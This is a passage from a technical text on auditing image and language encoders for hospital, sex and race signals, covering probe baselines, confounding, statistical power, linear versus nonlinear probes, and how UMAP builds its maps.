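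On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov's probe was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random ones, while the description length was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. At the input layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their description length was still longer (302 kilobits against 173). Across ten versions of the probe at that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but their description length was longer in all ten. An auditor working with tiles should build the blocks from whole patients, as for any other split.

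### What an untrained network already provides

None of these controls tests whether a probe could find the same information without the encoder's training. A network with random weights still computes its output from the image, so if one scanner makes brighter images than another, the outputs will usually differ too, and a linear probe can detect the difference. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the encoder and on the raw input provides two more baselines.

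Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, used probes to predict site and sex from 3-D brain scans of 546 people at six sites. Scores are balanced accuracy, rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the deepest layer, the probe for site scored 0.948 on an encoder pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans and 0.926 on one pretrained on CT scans. On an untrained network with the same architecture, it scored 0.956. Rahbar then shrank each scan to a block of 12 × 12 × 12 values, much too coarse to show fine anatomy, and fitted probes directly to those 1,728 numbers. They scored 0.95 for site and only 0.33 for sex.

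Pretraining evidently doesn't need to teach these encoders to recognise sites, though the 0.948 alone would probably have suggested that it does. Rahbar deliberately left the scans almost unprocessed, without removing the skull, correcting uneven brightness or aligning the heads, so coarse differences between sites could easily survive. With more thorough preprocessing, the raw baseline might well be lower, and pretraining would have more room to improve on it.

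The comparison also has to be repeated over many splits. On a single split, pretraining appeared to help with sex, age or autism diagnosis in five of 30 comparisons. The largest gap was for diagnosis, where the pretrained network scored 0.241 and the untrained network scored 0.084. Averaged over 50 splits, that gap shrank to 0.023.

An earlier example of this problem is in *A study on the distribution of social biases* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022), which applied 39 tests for social bias to vision networks, including ones with random weights. Each test measured, without training a probe, whether the vectors for pictures of one group, such as thin people, were closer to those for pleasant pictures than another group's were. It then compared the result with up to 10,000 random shufflings of the groups. At a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about two positive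 results in 39 tests, but the random networks gave at least ten in most layers.

In one test of a random network, pictures of Abraham Lincoln were closer to pleasant images than pictures of Donald Trump were. Sirotkin and colleagues then scrambled the pixels of both men's pictures so that no face remained. The p-value fell from 0.05 to 0.004, making the apparent bias more statistically significant, because the network was responding to the mix of pixel values. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) similarly connects many associations in the early layers of trained networks, including ones about skin tone and weight, to features such as brightness.

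In language models, an untrained baseline can be surprisingly strong because random layers still preserve information about which words are in the text. Voita and Titov found that a probe for parts of speech was 97.8% accurate on trained ELMo and 95.7% accurate when the layers above the word vectors had random weights. Description length showed a clearer difference, at 192 kilobits for the trained model and 294 for the one with random layers.

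Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, built this comparison into their definition of bias. They probed BERT and similar language models for the gender of the people described in 396,347 short biographies. By their definition, a layer shows gender bias if

compression (trained) − compression (random weights) > δ

where δ is a chosen threshold. (They write the compression ratio upside down, but in their results a higher value means more accessible gender information, as it does for Voita and Titov.) In every model, the trained network fell below the random one at some layer, usually close to the end, and then rose to its highest value at the final layer. For BERT-base that value was 23.5, which works out at about 0.04 bits per biography. Biographies tend to contain "he" or "she", so it isn't surprising that a random network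 retains a good deal of this information too.

Under this definition, a layer counts as unbiased even if gender is easy to read from it, as long as gender can be read just as well from an untrained network. That is reasonable for measuring what training added. It is less helpful to a hospital that plans to build a classifier on the vectors, because information that was already obvious in the input can become a shortcut just as easily. Rahbar's untrained baseline therefore changes the explanation for the site score but doesn't reduce the risk that a classifier will use site as a shortcut.

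### When the probe detects something else

Imagine two hospitals that each contribute 100 tiles. Hospital A treats more advanced cancers:

| | Tumour tiles | Healthy tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 80 | 20 |
| Hospital B | 20 | 80 |

Now suppose the encoder records whether a tile contains tumour and nothing about stain or scanner. The probe does best by labelling tumour tiles "A" and healthy tiles "B". It gets 80 tiles right at each hospital, for an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.80. A permutation test on enough patients would confirm that this score is above chance, but the probe is relying only on tumour status, which the encoder is supposed to represent.

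The auditor can expose this by scoring the tumour tiles and the healthy tiles separately (stratifying). Among tumour tiles, the probe always predicts "A", so its balanced accuracy and AUROC are at chance, although its plain accuracy is still 80%.

Matching does the same job by changing the data. The auditor keeps 20 tumour tiles and 20 healthy ones from each hospital. The same strategy now gets A's tumour tiles and B's healthy tiles right and the others wrong, so it scores 40 out of 80. The auditor should also match the training data, because a probe fitted to unmatched tiles will give weight to tumour status even if the stain is also available. On matched test tiles, that weight will lower the probe's score and hide some of the site signature.

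Matching discards 60% of the tiles in this example, and it works only if the hospitals supplied some of the same cancer types. According to *Biased data, biased AI*, 57 of the 141 institutions in The Cancer Genome Atlas supplied slides of a single cancer type. An institution that sent only kidney tumours cannot be matched with one that sent only breast tumours.

A third option is to remove the suspected variables' effects from the vectors and fit the probe to what is left. When Rahbar did this for age, sex and diagnosis, the site scores stayed at 95% to 99.8% of their original values, so those three variables explain very little of the brain-scan result. Unrecorded differences, such as how much people moved in the scanner, could still contribute. Stratifying and matching have the same limit.

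#### Hospitals that pass for biology

Confounding can also work in the opposite direction, when a model that seems to detect something about patients is actually detecting their hospital. In the best-known case, Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict genetic ancestry from breast cancer slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas, where hospitals differ in their patients' ancestry, age, tumour type and outcomes. The networks reached an AUROC of 0.798 when slides from the same hospitals appeared in the training and test data, but 0.507, close to chance, when each hospital's slides appeared in only one of the two.

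The score for predicting ancestry in one type of lung cancer also fell, from 0.789 to 0.504. For colorectal cancer it fell only from 0.883 to 0.795, so those slides may carry some information about ancestry beyond which hospital they came from. The score for predicting whether a patient's disease would progress within three years dropped from 0.589 to 0.485 for the same lung cancer. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict with the ordinary split, 20 were no longer detectable. Features with a visible basis in the tissue, such as tumour grade, mostly remained predictable.

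These were fully trained networks, not probes, but a probe for ancestry or sex could fail for the same reason, and the remedy is again to hold out whole hospitals. This remedy can be too strict because, as Howard and colleagues point out, it hides any real link between tissue and outcome that exists at only one hospital.

Howard and colleagues also ran a simulation to test whether networks identify a hospital more from stain or from biology. They took 69 breast cancer slides from one hospital and trained networks to pick out 23 of them. They varied how many of the 23 came from tumours without oestrogen receptors, a biological difference that shows in the tissue, and how many carried an artificial stain. Performance improved steadily as the biological difference grew, but this pattern disappeared once enough slides had the stain. With the stain on all 23, AUROC was 1.00, and the most effective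 colour correction only reduced it to 0.934. They conclude that networks identify hospitals so well more because of how slides are processed than because of differences between patients. The simulation makes this plausible, although its result must depend on the strength of the artificial stain.

Later work has tried more directly to rule out differences between patients as the explanation. *Biased data, biased AI* repeated its comparison of two encoders separately within each of 30 cancer types. Vectors from the encoder trained to classify cancers still identified the hospital 14 percentage points more accurately, on average, than those from the encoder trained on everyday pictures. The study also used the vectors to search 40 prostate slides for the five most similar to each of ten prostate cancer slides from the University of Pittsburgh. If the hospital made no difference, about 10 of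 the 50 results would have come from Pittsburgh, but 43 did. Cancer type can't explain this, since all the slides showed prostate cancer, but the patients' cancers could still differ in grade or stage.

Here training does seem to have added information about the hospital, whereas in Rahbar's brain scans it added none. One likely reason is that cancer types are very unevenly distributed across the archive's hospitals, so recognising the hospital helps a network learn to classify cancers. The brain encoder was trained without labels, so recognising the hospital gave it no such advantage. The pathology comparison is harder to interpret, however, because neither of its encoders was untrained, and its classifier had two hidden layers, so part of the gain may not be linearly decodable.

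### Whether the probe works on other data

A probe can pass all the earlier checks and still depend on patterns specific to one dataset. If the probe predicts a patient's sex, an auditor can test for this by holding out whole hospitals. A probe that predicts the hospital has to be tested on new material from the same hospitals, because it can't identify hospitals it wasn't trained on. In an archive where several hospitals supplied slides of many kinds of cancer, the auditor could fit the probe to breast slides and test it on lung slides. If it still identifies the hospital, it probably relies on how the hospital prepares and scans tissue.

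This differs from repeating the whole analysis elsewhere, as Rahbar did by fitting new probes to six other sites. The site scores there were between 0.79 and 0.88 at the deepest layer. That shows the finding recurs, but not that the sites differ in the same way in both datasets.

Mishra and colleagues measured how much different changes in the data reduce a probe's performance. Their probes distinguish correct from wrong answers rather than detecting site or gender, but the design would also suit those variables. They took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with a correct and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's shorthand and internet slang. They fitted the probes to four language models' representations of the textbook versions. On new textbook questions, AUROC averaged 0.775.

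| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.031 |
| Writing style | 0.095 |
| Question collection: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Question collection: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA the probes were barely better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting 100 of its questions in the original format barely changed the AUROC (0.559 against 0.561), and the drops due to style and specialty, even combined, were too small to explain the loss. Mishra and colleagues suspect, by elimination, that the cause is how the wrong answers were written. If so, the probes had partly learned what wrong answers look like in one exam, and testing on that exam alone could not have revealed this.

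A probe can fail to transfer even when the information is present in the new data. When Mishra and colleagues fitted the probes to a mixture of all four styles, they recovered 0.061 of AUROC on the three styles other than textbook, so the weights learned from textbook prose had missed some of the available information. It is therefore worth also fitting a fresh probe to the new dataset. If the fresh probe succeeds where the old one failed, both datasets encode the variable, but along different directions in the latent space.

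Thresholds transfer even less well than rankings. For one language model, the best threshold for calling an answer correct ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. AUROC needs no threshold, so it is the better score for a transfer test.

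## Deciding whether a low probe score clears the model

Suppose an auditor fits a linear probe for sex, tests it on new patients and gets an AUROC of 0.53. The encoder may still carry information about sex. The test may have been too small to tell 0.53 from 0.60, most of the inputs may have contained no sign of sex, or the encoder may store the information in a form that no weighted sum can recover. A low probe score is weak evidence that the encoder lacks the information unless the test had high power, meaning a high chance of detecting an effect that is really there.

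### Too few cases

When a probe is only guessing, its AUROC still varies around 0.5 from one test group to the next. With n₁ test cases in one category and n₂ in the other, the standard deviation is

σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁n₂))

An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm calls the variable decodable when the score exceeds 0.5 + 1.645σ₀. For an 80% chance of passing that mark, the probe's true AUROC has to be about 0.5 + (1.645 + 0.842)σ₀, which works out as follows:

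| Independent test cases | Categories split 50/50 | Categories split 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 400 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 1,600 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

With 400 patients split evenly between two groups, an auditor would fail to detect a true AUROC of 0.55 nearly half the time. Many tiles from one patient provide only as much information as a few independent cases.

A probe can also score low because it was trained on too few patients, and a large test group doesn't fix that. When there are fewer training patients than numbers in a vector, training may produce weights that work poorly on new patients even if better weights exist. The auditor can check for this by refitting the probe on a quarter, a half and all of the training patients. If the score still rises between half and all, more patients would probably raise it further.

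A p-value above 0.05 does not show that a score is at chance, because a small enough study will produce one even when the score is above chance. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) tested whether patients whose sex, race or age is strongly encoded are also easier to identify as members of a model's training data. To avoid this problem, it used equivalence tests, which count an association as zero only if its whole confidence interval falls within limits chosen beforehand. The limits for correlations were ±0.1, and all 72 correlations on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, fell inside them.

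The same rule works for a probe. The auditor first decides what AUROC would be too small to matter, say 0.55, and reports that the variable is not linearly decodable only if the whole interval lies below it. With 400 patients, even a score of 0.50 would fail, because its 95% interval reaches 0.557. With 1,600 patients, the interval around the same score reaches only 0.528, so the encoder would pass.

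If the study is already finished, the auditor can at least state the smallest effect it could have detected. Kim and colleagues did this for a failed attempt to narrow performance gaps. Their data ruled out average reductions larger than about 0.002 AUROC, but not smaller ones.

Comparing two probes, such as a linear and a nonlinear one, needs its own power calculation. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) uses McNemar's test, which counts only the cases that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. If one probe alone is right on b cases and the other alone on c, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and the difference is significant at the 5% level when this exceeds 3.84. Suppose that among 1,000 cases the linear probe alone is right on 40 and the nonlinear probe alone on 60. The statistic is 400 / 100 = 4, so the difference is significant. With 200 cases in the same proportions,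 the statistic is 0.8 and the difference is not significant. To estimate power, the paper repeats the test on many random samples of the test data and counts how often the result is significant. It treats 80% power as the usual minimum.

### Inputs that carry no sign of the variable

Extra cases help less when most of them give the probe nothing to find. A chest X-ray nearly always shows some anatomy that differs between the sexes, but many sentences contain no clue to anyone's gender. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, worked out how far this dilution lowers a probe's score. Their model has two groups, such as texts about men and texts about women, and rests on four assumptions:

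- A fraction α of the inputs, called the purity, carries a sign of the group. The fraction is the same in both groups.
- The vectors of these marked inputs form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud around a centre for each group.
- The vectors of unmarked inputs form a cloud around the midpoint between the two centres and contain no information about the group.
- All three clouds have the same size and shape.

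The separation s is the distance between the groups' centres, measured in standard deviations of the best probe's score within one group (the Mahalanobis distance).

To derive the AUROC, take one random case from each group. Both are marked with probability α². Their scores then differ by s on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of √2, so the right one is higher with probability Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution lying below x standard deviations. With probability 2α(1 − α), only one of the two is marked. The unmarked one scores around the midpoint, which halves the average difference and gives Φ(s/(2√2)). With probability (1 − α)² neither is marked, and the order is a coin toss. Adding these up gives the purity law:

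AUROC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

If s = 2, Φ(s/√2) is 0.921 and Φ(s/(2√2)) is 0.760. The best probe then reaches 0.92 if every text is marked. If 30% are marked, it reaches 0.09 × 0.921 + 0.42 × 0.760 + 0.245 = 0.65, and if 10% are marked, it reaches 0.55. Only the share of marked texts changes between these cases, while the encoder stays the same. Under these assumptions a nonlinear probe can't do better, because the unmarked texts contain no information it could use.

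Combining the law with the noise in AUROC gives the lowest purity at which an audit is likely to detect anything:

α* ≈ 2.05(z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

Here n is the number of held-out cases, divided evenly between the groups. The value of z₁ depends on the accepted rate of false alarms, and z₂ depends on the desired power. For s = 2, n = 400, 5% false alarms and 80% power, α* is 2.05 × (1.645 + 0.842) / (2 × 20), or about 0.13. If fewer than about 13% of the texts are marked, the audit will probably be inconclusive. To halve this threshold, the auditor needs four times as many cases.

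The formula slightly underestimates the required purity here because it assumes a very weak signal. Solving the purity law exactly gives 0.14. The formula also assumes the best possible probe, but a real probe has to learn its weights from data. In Hai and Li's simulations, real probes needed a purity about 2 to 2.5 times the threshold, which would be roughly 0.3 in this example. Greater separation stops helping once s passes about 6, and with 300 cases the best probe then still needs a purity of 0.05 to 0.06 for a 50% chance of detection.

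Cross-validation further raises the number of cases needed. When Hai and Li pooled the test scores from five folds and ran the whole procedure on pure noise, the AUROC varied 1.2 to 1.3 times as much as σ₀ implies. They now multiply σ₀ by 1.4 to be safe, which about doubles the number of cases. Treating five repeats of the cross-validation as independent was much worse, raising the false alarm rate from the intended 5% to between 22% and 37%.

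#### How well the law fits

Hai and Li tested the law on six language models: four sizes of GPT-2, plus BERT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For gender, race, religion and age, they wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in a marker such as "man" or "woman", along with neutral versions with words like "person". When every sentence was marked, the probes had an AUROC of 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute. With 300 sentences, 30% of them marked, the scores were between 0.67 and 0.73, below the law's predicted ceiling of about 0.755.

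They then estimated s from the marked sentences alone and predicted the scores at nine levels of purity. They averaged the error along the curve for each of the 24 combinations. The median of these averages was 0.015, and the largest was 0.048, for gender in BERT. Most of the real scores fell below the prediction, as expected, since the prediction is a ceiling.

The fit is good, but the test was not very demanding. The estimated s was above 8 in every combination, and at that level the predicted curve barely depends on s. Hai and Li had also mixed the sentences themselves and labelled the neutral ones at random, so those labels could not carry information about the group. The results therefore confirm the arithmetic of dilution more than the picture of three equal clouds. When Hai and Li instead fitted s to each curve, it mostly came out between 3 and 6, far below the direct estimates. In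 a stricter test on simulated data with a known s, the law was accurate to within 0.006 for a probe with the ideal weights.

#### Where the assumptions fail

Real text often carries information about gender even without an explicit marker. Hai and Li applied their probes, trained on explicitly gendered sentences, to neutral sentences about occupations. The probes separated occupations held mostly by men from those held mostly by women with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87. When Hai and Li then made the labels of the neutral sentences match the occupational stereotype 75% of the time, the score at low purity levelled off between 0.64 and 0.69 instead of sinking towards 0.5. In such a corpus, counting only explicit mentions of gender would understate the signal available to the probe.

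Estimates of s from templates are also likely to be too high. When a language model paraphrased the sentences to sound more natural, s fell by roughly half, and for gender in Qwen it fell from 8.3 to 2.8. An auditor who uses templates to plan the sample size will tend to collect too few cases.

In medical images, the division into marked and unmarked inputs fits a letter that a hospital prints on some of its X-rays, because the letter is either there or not. It fits a stain less well, because a stain colours every tile, some more strongly than others, and the division doesn't account for differences in strength.

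The assumption of equal clouds also rules out nonlinear encoding. The toy encoder that stored the hospital in the product of two numbers gives both hospitals the same centre, so s is 0 and the law predicts an AUROC of 0.5. Yet a probe that multiplies the two numbers makes no errors. The law's ceiling applies to nonlinear probes only if the representations contain no such nonlinear structure.

### Information that a linear probe cannot reach

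Early attempts to remove gender from word vectors, an older technology in which each word has one fixed vector, left gender information that a classifier could still recover. Bolukbasi and colleagues defined a gender direction, roughly the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", and altered the vectors of words such as "nurse" to have no component along it, which removed the bias by that measure. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 5,000 words that had leaned most towards "he" or "she" before the alteration and trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them to recover the original leaning. It was right for 88.9% of the other 4,000 words, compared with 98.3% before the alteration. Accuracy was 96.5% for another set of vectors, designed to confine gender to one number that could then be dropped. "Nurse" was no longer closer to feminine words like "she" than to masculine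 ones, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

The surviving gender information could still be decoded linearly, along directions other than the one that had been removed. Gonen and Goldberg also had an algorithm sort the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters without any labels, and for Bolukbasi and colleagues' vectors the clusters matched the words' original gender leaning 92.5% of the time. The algorithm puts each word with the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between the clusters is flat and a weighted sum of the vector's numbers can reproduce it. The false all-clear came from checking one fixed direction instead of fitting a new probe.

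A newly trained linear probe can also miss information that is still in the vectors. Askari and Golnari applied erasure to chest X-ray vectors from an encoder called RAD-DINO. Erasure alters vectors to try to remove whatever linear probes can find. The linear probe's AUROC for race fell from 0.802 to 0.541, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 0.666. For sex in another encoder, BiomedCLIP, the linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.564, while the neural network reached 0.794. An auditor with only a linear probe might have called both variables nearly absent. Because these vectors had been altered, the result doesn't show whether linear probes also miss variables in vectors from ordinary encoders.

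#### Did linear probes miss race in chest X-rays?

*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents software that looks for possible shortcuts by running many detectors on the same vectors. The team applied 13 detectors to chest X-rays, using 2,000 images from CheXpert with seven encoders and about 1,500 from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, with four. The linear probe flagged sex in nine of the 11 combinations of encoder and dataset. It never flagged race, although other detectors did in all 11. Cajas and colleagues conclude that race has a weaker, more distributed or nonlinear encoding, and warn that auditors who rely on linear probes could wrongly declare a model safe.

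The detectors that did flag race are weak evidence. Three of the 13 fired on every null dataset, where the simulated vectors had no difference between the groups. A fourth did so when the vectors had 512 numbers, fewer than RAD-DINO's 768. Without these four, the only detector that flagged race on MIMIC-CXR for three of the four encoders was a clustering method. That method did not fire on null data, but in the software's simulations it also fired when the groups differed by a simple shift, which a linear probe can find, so its result for race is not evidence of nonlinear encoding. Cajas and colleagues advise leaving out the three detectors that always fire, and describe the remaining agreement as moderate.

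The probe also missed age in all 11 combinations, but Askari and Golnari decoded age from RAD-DINO's vectors on CheXpert with a linear probe that scored 0.872. Their result counts against the same reasoning applied to age, which would imply that age is nonlinearly encoded. Each encoder's pattern of detections was identical for age and race. Cajas and colleagues attribute this match to their fixed thresholds, which can hide real differences between attributes.

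Larger samples test the inference directly, and race is evidently linearly decodable in them. With 15,000 patients from CheXpert and the same RAD-DINO encoder, Askari and Golnari's linear probe decoded race at 0.802 and their neural network at 0.804, so the nonlinear probe added almost nothing. For BiomedCLIP, the linear probe did better than the network, at 0.704 against 0.683. On 182,084 images from MIMIC-CXR, Kim and colleagues' linear probes decoded race at 0.71 to 0.90, depending on the encoder.

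Small training groups and fixed thresholds are plausible reasons why the ShortKit-ML probe missed race. The paper mentions 70% accuracy as a mark of high risk, and a probe can fall below such a threshold while scoring well above chance. A shortage of test cases is an unlikely reason, since an AUROC of 0.80 should be distinguishable from chance even with 100 patients. For MIMIC-CXR, Cajas and colleagues also merged Black, Asian, Hispanic and other patients into one non-White group, which they acknowledge may have hidden patterns specific to one of those groups. Kim and colleagues compared only Black and White patients, which is probably an easier task.

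A linear probe does not necessarily find everything about race that an X-ray contains. In Gichoya and colleagues' *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, networks trained in full to recognise race reached 0.91 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from datasets they had not trained on. Either the frozen encoders discard some of this information or the probes fail to recover it.

#### A small network against a linear probe

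Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, found a more striking difference between probes. They studied six encoders that had learned to match X-rays with the text of radiologists' reports. Using MIMIC-CXR images split by patient, they tried a linear probe, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each case according to the most similar training cases, and a neural network with one hidden layer. These are the AUROCs:

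| Encoder | Race, linear | Race, nearest neighbours | Race, network | Sex, linear | Sex, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| BioViL | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| BioViL-T | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| CheXzero | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

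BioViL's scores suggest that a small network can recover race from its representations but a linear probe cannot. Some of the linear scores are oddly low, however, and results for CheXzero from another study provide a check. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, logistic regression on CheXzero's encoder reached 0.92 for sex and 0.78 for identifying Black patients, also on MIMIC images. The score for sex nearly matches the small network's 0.93 in the table. The two studies used different images and may have taken the vectors from different layers, but the comparison suggests that much of the apparent nonlinearity comes from poorly fitted linear probes. An auditor should therefore recheck the linear fit before concluding that a variable is nonlinearly encoded.

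The nearest-neighbour classifier was close to chance for race in almost every encoder, including CXR-CLIP, where the linear probe reached 0.82. A linear probe can give most of its weight to the few directions that differ between the groups. The nearest-neighbour classifier uses ordinary distance, which counts every direction, so differences in anatomy and disease can hide a small but consistent difference between groups. Sourget and colleagues also plotted the vectors in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation. They saw no clear pattern by sex, race or age, even for attributes that their probes decoded well.

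A nonlinear probe is still worth running, but it needs more data than a linear one and can easily score lower. In 72 comparisons with 300 sentences each, Hai and Li found that a small neural network typically scored 0.015 below the linear probe, and a support vector machine with curved boundaries 0.068 below. The linear probe detected the attribute in 69 of the 72 comparisons, the neural network in 53 and the support vector machine in 46. *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* reports a similar pattern for clinical predictions from CT scans, where logistic regression beat every neural-network probe by 0.014 for the encoder MedImageInsight and 0.021 for the encoder MedSigLIP. A low score from a nonlinear probe therefore needs the same power calculation as a low score from a linear one.

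How much nonlinear encoding matters depends on what will be built on the vectors. A prediction layer that computes a single weighted sum is itself a linear probe, so if no weighted sum ranks one group above the other, the model's own score doesn't either. The score could still be higher for one group among patients with the disease and lower for that group among healthy patients, with the two differences canceling. The auditor should therefore fit probes within each diagnosis too. If the prediction layer is nonlinear, or the encoder is trained further, a low linear probe score no longer rules out even an overall difference between the groups. After Kim and colleagues subtracted the linearly predictable part of each attribute from their vectors, a small neural network could still decode sex at 0.97 and race at 0.91.

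## How UMAP turns representations into a map

Unlike a linear probe, ordinary UMAP works only from the distances between vectors. It first links each tile to its nearest neighbours in the latent space and weights each link. Then it places one point per tile on a plane and moves the points until linked ones lie close together.

### Weighting the neighbours

For each tile i, UMAP finds the k tiles whose vectors are closest to its own. If d(i, j) is the distance between the vectors of tiles i and j, the link from i to its neighbour j gets the weight

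w(i→j) = exp(−max(0, d(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the distance from tile i to its nearest neighbour, which therefore always gets a weight of exp(0) = 1. UMAP ignores distances of exactly zero when it sets ρᵢ, and the max(0, …) keeps duplicate tiles from getting weights above 1. σᵢ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. UMAP searches for the σᵢ that makes the weights of all k neighbours add up to log₂ k, a target that McInnes and colleagues chose because it worked well in their experiments.

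Suppose k is 4 and the neighbours lie at distances 2, 3, 4 and 5. Then ρ is 2 and the weights must add up to log₂ 4 = 2. The nearest neighbour has weight 1, so the other three weights must add up to 1. Solving exp(−1/σ) + exp(−2/σ) + exp(−3/σ) = 1 gives σ ≈ 1.64.

| Distance | Distance − ρ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.544 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.296 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.161 |

Unlike the formula, the standard Python package, umap-learn, counts each tile as its own first neighbour, as McInnes's *Source code for umap.umap_* shows. The default setting of 15 neighbours therefore links a tile to 14 others, whose weights add up to log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9.

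These links run in one direction, and tile j may weight tile i differently or not list it at all. UMAP merges the two weights into one:

wᵢⱼ = w(i→j) + w(j→i) − w(i→j) × w(j→i)

If each weight is the probability that a link exists, and the two links are independent, the merged weight is the probability that at least one of them exists. Weights of 0.296 and 0.5 merge into 0.648. If i is not among j's nearest neighbors, the merged weight stays at 0.296. If neither is among the other's nearest neighbors, the merged weight is 0, as it is for nearly every pair. With the default setting, at most 140,000 of the roughly 50 million pairs among 10,000 tiles have a link.

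### Placing the points

UMAP also needs a measure of how close two points are on the map. If d now stands for the distance between them on the plane, their similarity is

v = 1 / (1 + a·d^(2b))

UMAP chooses the constants a and b by fitting the curve to a target that equals 1 up to a distance set by the parameter min_dist and then decays exponentially. With the default min_dist of 0.1, a is about 1.58 and b about 0.90, so the similarity is 0.98 at a distance of 0.1, 0.39 at a distance of 1 and 0.08 at a distance of 3.

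The stated aim is to make the similarities on the map match the weights from the latent space. The mismatch is the cross-entropy, summed over all pairs of tiles:

C = Σ [w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v))]

A pair contributes nothing when v = w. The weights are fixed by this stage, so minimising C is the same as minimising

−Σ [w log v + (1 − w) log(1 − v)]

The first term pulls linked points together. For a pair with weight 1, it falls from 2.5 to 0.9 as the distance on the map shrinks from 3 to 1. The second term pushes unlinked points apart. For a pair with weight 0, it falls from 0.49 to 0.09 as the distance grows from 1 to 3.

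Computing the push for all 50 million pairs would be slow, so the software uses a random sample of them. In each pass, it selects each link with a probability equal to the link's weight and pulls the two linked points together. After each pull, it draws five tiles at random, which are nearly always non-neighbours, and pushes one of the two points away from them. The moves get smaller with each pass, reaching zero after 200 passes for a large dataset or 500 for a small one.

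### The loss that the software actually minimises

Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out what these random pulls and pushes amount to on average. The pull agrees with the cross-entropy, but the push is far too weak. In the formula, the push on an unlinked pair has a weight of 1. In the software, point i gets pushed only after a pull on one of its links, which happens about Dᵢ times per pass, where Dᵢ is the sum of its weights. Each time, the software draws m tiles out of n, so it draws a particular tile j about mDᵢ/n times. Averaging this with the pushes that start from j gives the actual weight of the push:

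rᵢⱼ = m(Dᵢ + Dⱼ) / (2n)

With 10,000 tiles, m = 5 and D close to 3.9, r is about 0.002, or one five-hundredth of the stated weight. (The derivation assumes that the randomly drawn tile moves too. In the standard software it stays put, but Damrich and Hamprecht found that this makes no qualitative difference.)

Replacing 1 − w with r changes the similarity that the software aims for. A pair's contribution is now smallest when

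v = w / (w + r)

For the four neighbours in the table, with r = 0.002, the target similarities are 0.998, 0.996, 0.993 and 0.988. These targets are practically equal, even though the weights differed by a factor of six. The target for tiles with no link is 0. The map therefore shows which tiles are on each other's neighbour lists, but almost nothing about how close the neighbours are.

Damrich and Hamprecht showed this with data from a roundworm, in which each vector records one cell's gene activity. They reversed the weights, so that a cell's most distant neighbour got the highest weight and its nearest the lowest. The map looked much the same, and if anything slightly better.

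They also gave UMAP 1,000 points that already lay on a plane, spread evenly over a ring with some width, and used the original positions as the starting layout. Although the points needed no reduction, UMAP made the ring almost as thin as a line, because every linked pair has a target similarity near 1 and gets pulled as close together as possible. UMAP also collapsed one type of worm cell into a line, although a simpler projection showed those cells spreading in two directions. Narrow filaments and very compact clumps on a map of tissue tiles may likewise come from the optimisation.

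Implementing the published formula more faithfully would not help. Under that formula, the ring's finished map had a worse loss (about 70,200) than a layout with all the points far apart (about 63,000). Damrich and Hamprecht cite an experiment by Böhm and colleagues in which minimising the formula more exactly drove the points apart. With the weakened repulsion, total attraction and total repulsion are similar in size. Damrich and Hamprecht conjecture that this balance, more than the carefully derived weights, makes UMAP's pictures useful.

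In *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph*, Yang (2026) proves the related result stated in the title. Spectral clustering is an older method that divides linked points into groups, with strong links within groups and weak links between them. On this account too, separate islands on a map reflect a shortage of links between groups of tiles. The map can show hospitals as fully separate even when their stains differ only slightly, if that difference leaves each tile with neighbours only from its own hospital.

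### What each setting changes

Two settings, n_neighbors and the distance metric, determine which tiles UMAP links. The others mainly affect how it draws the result.

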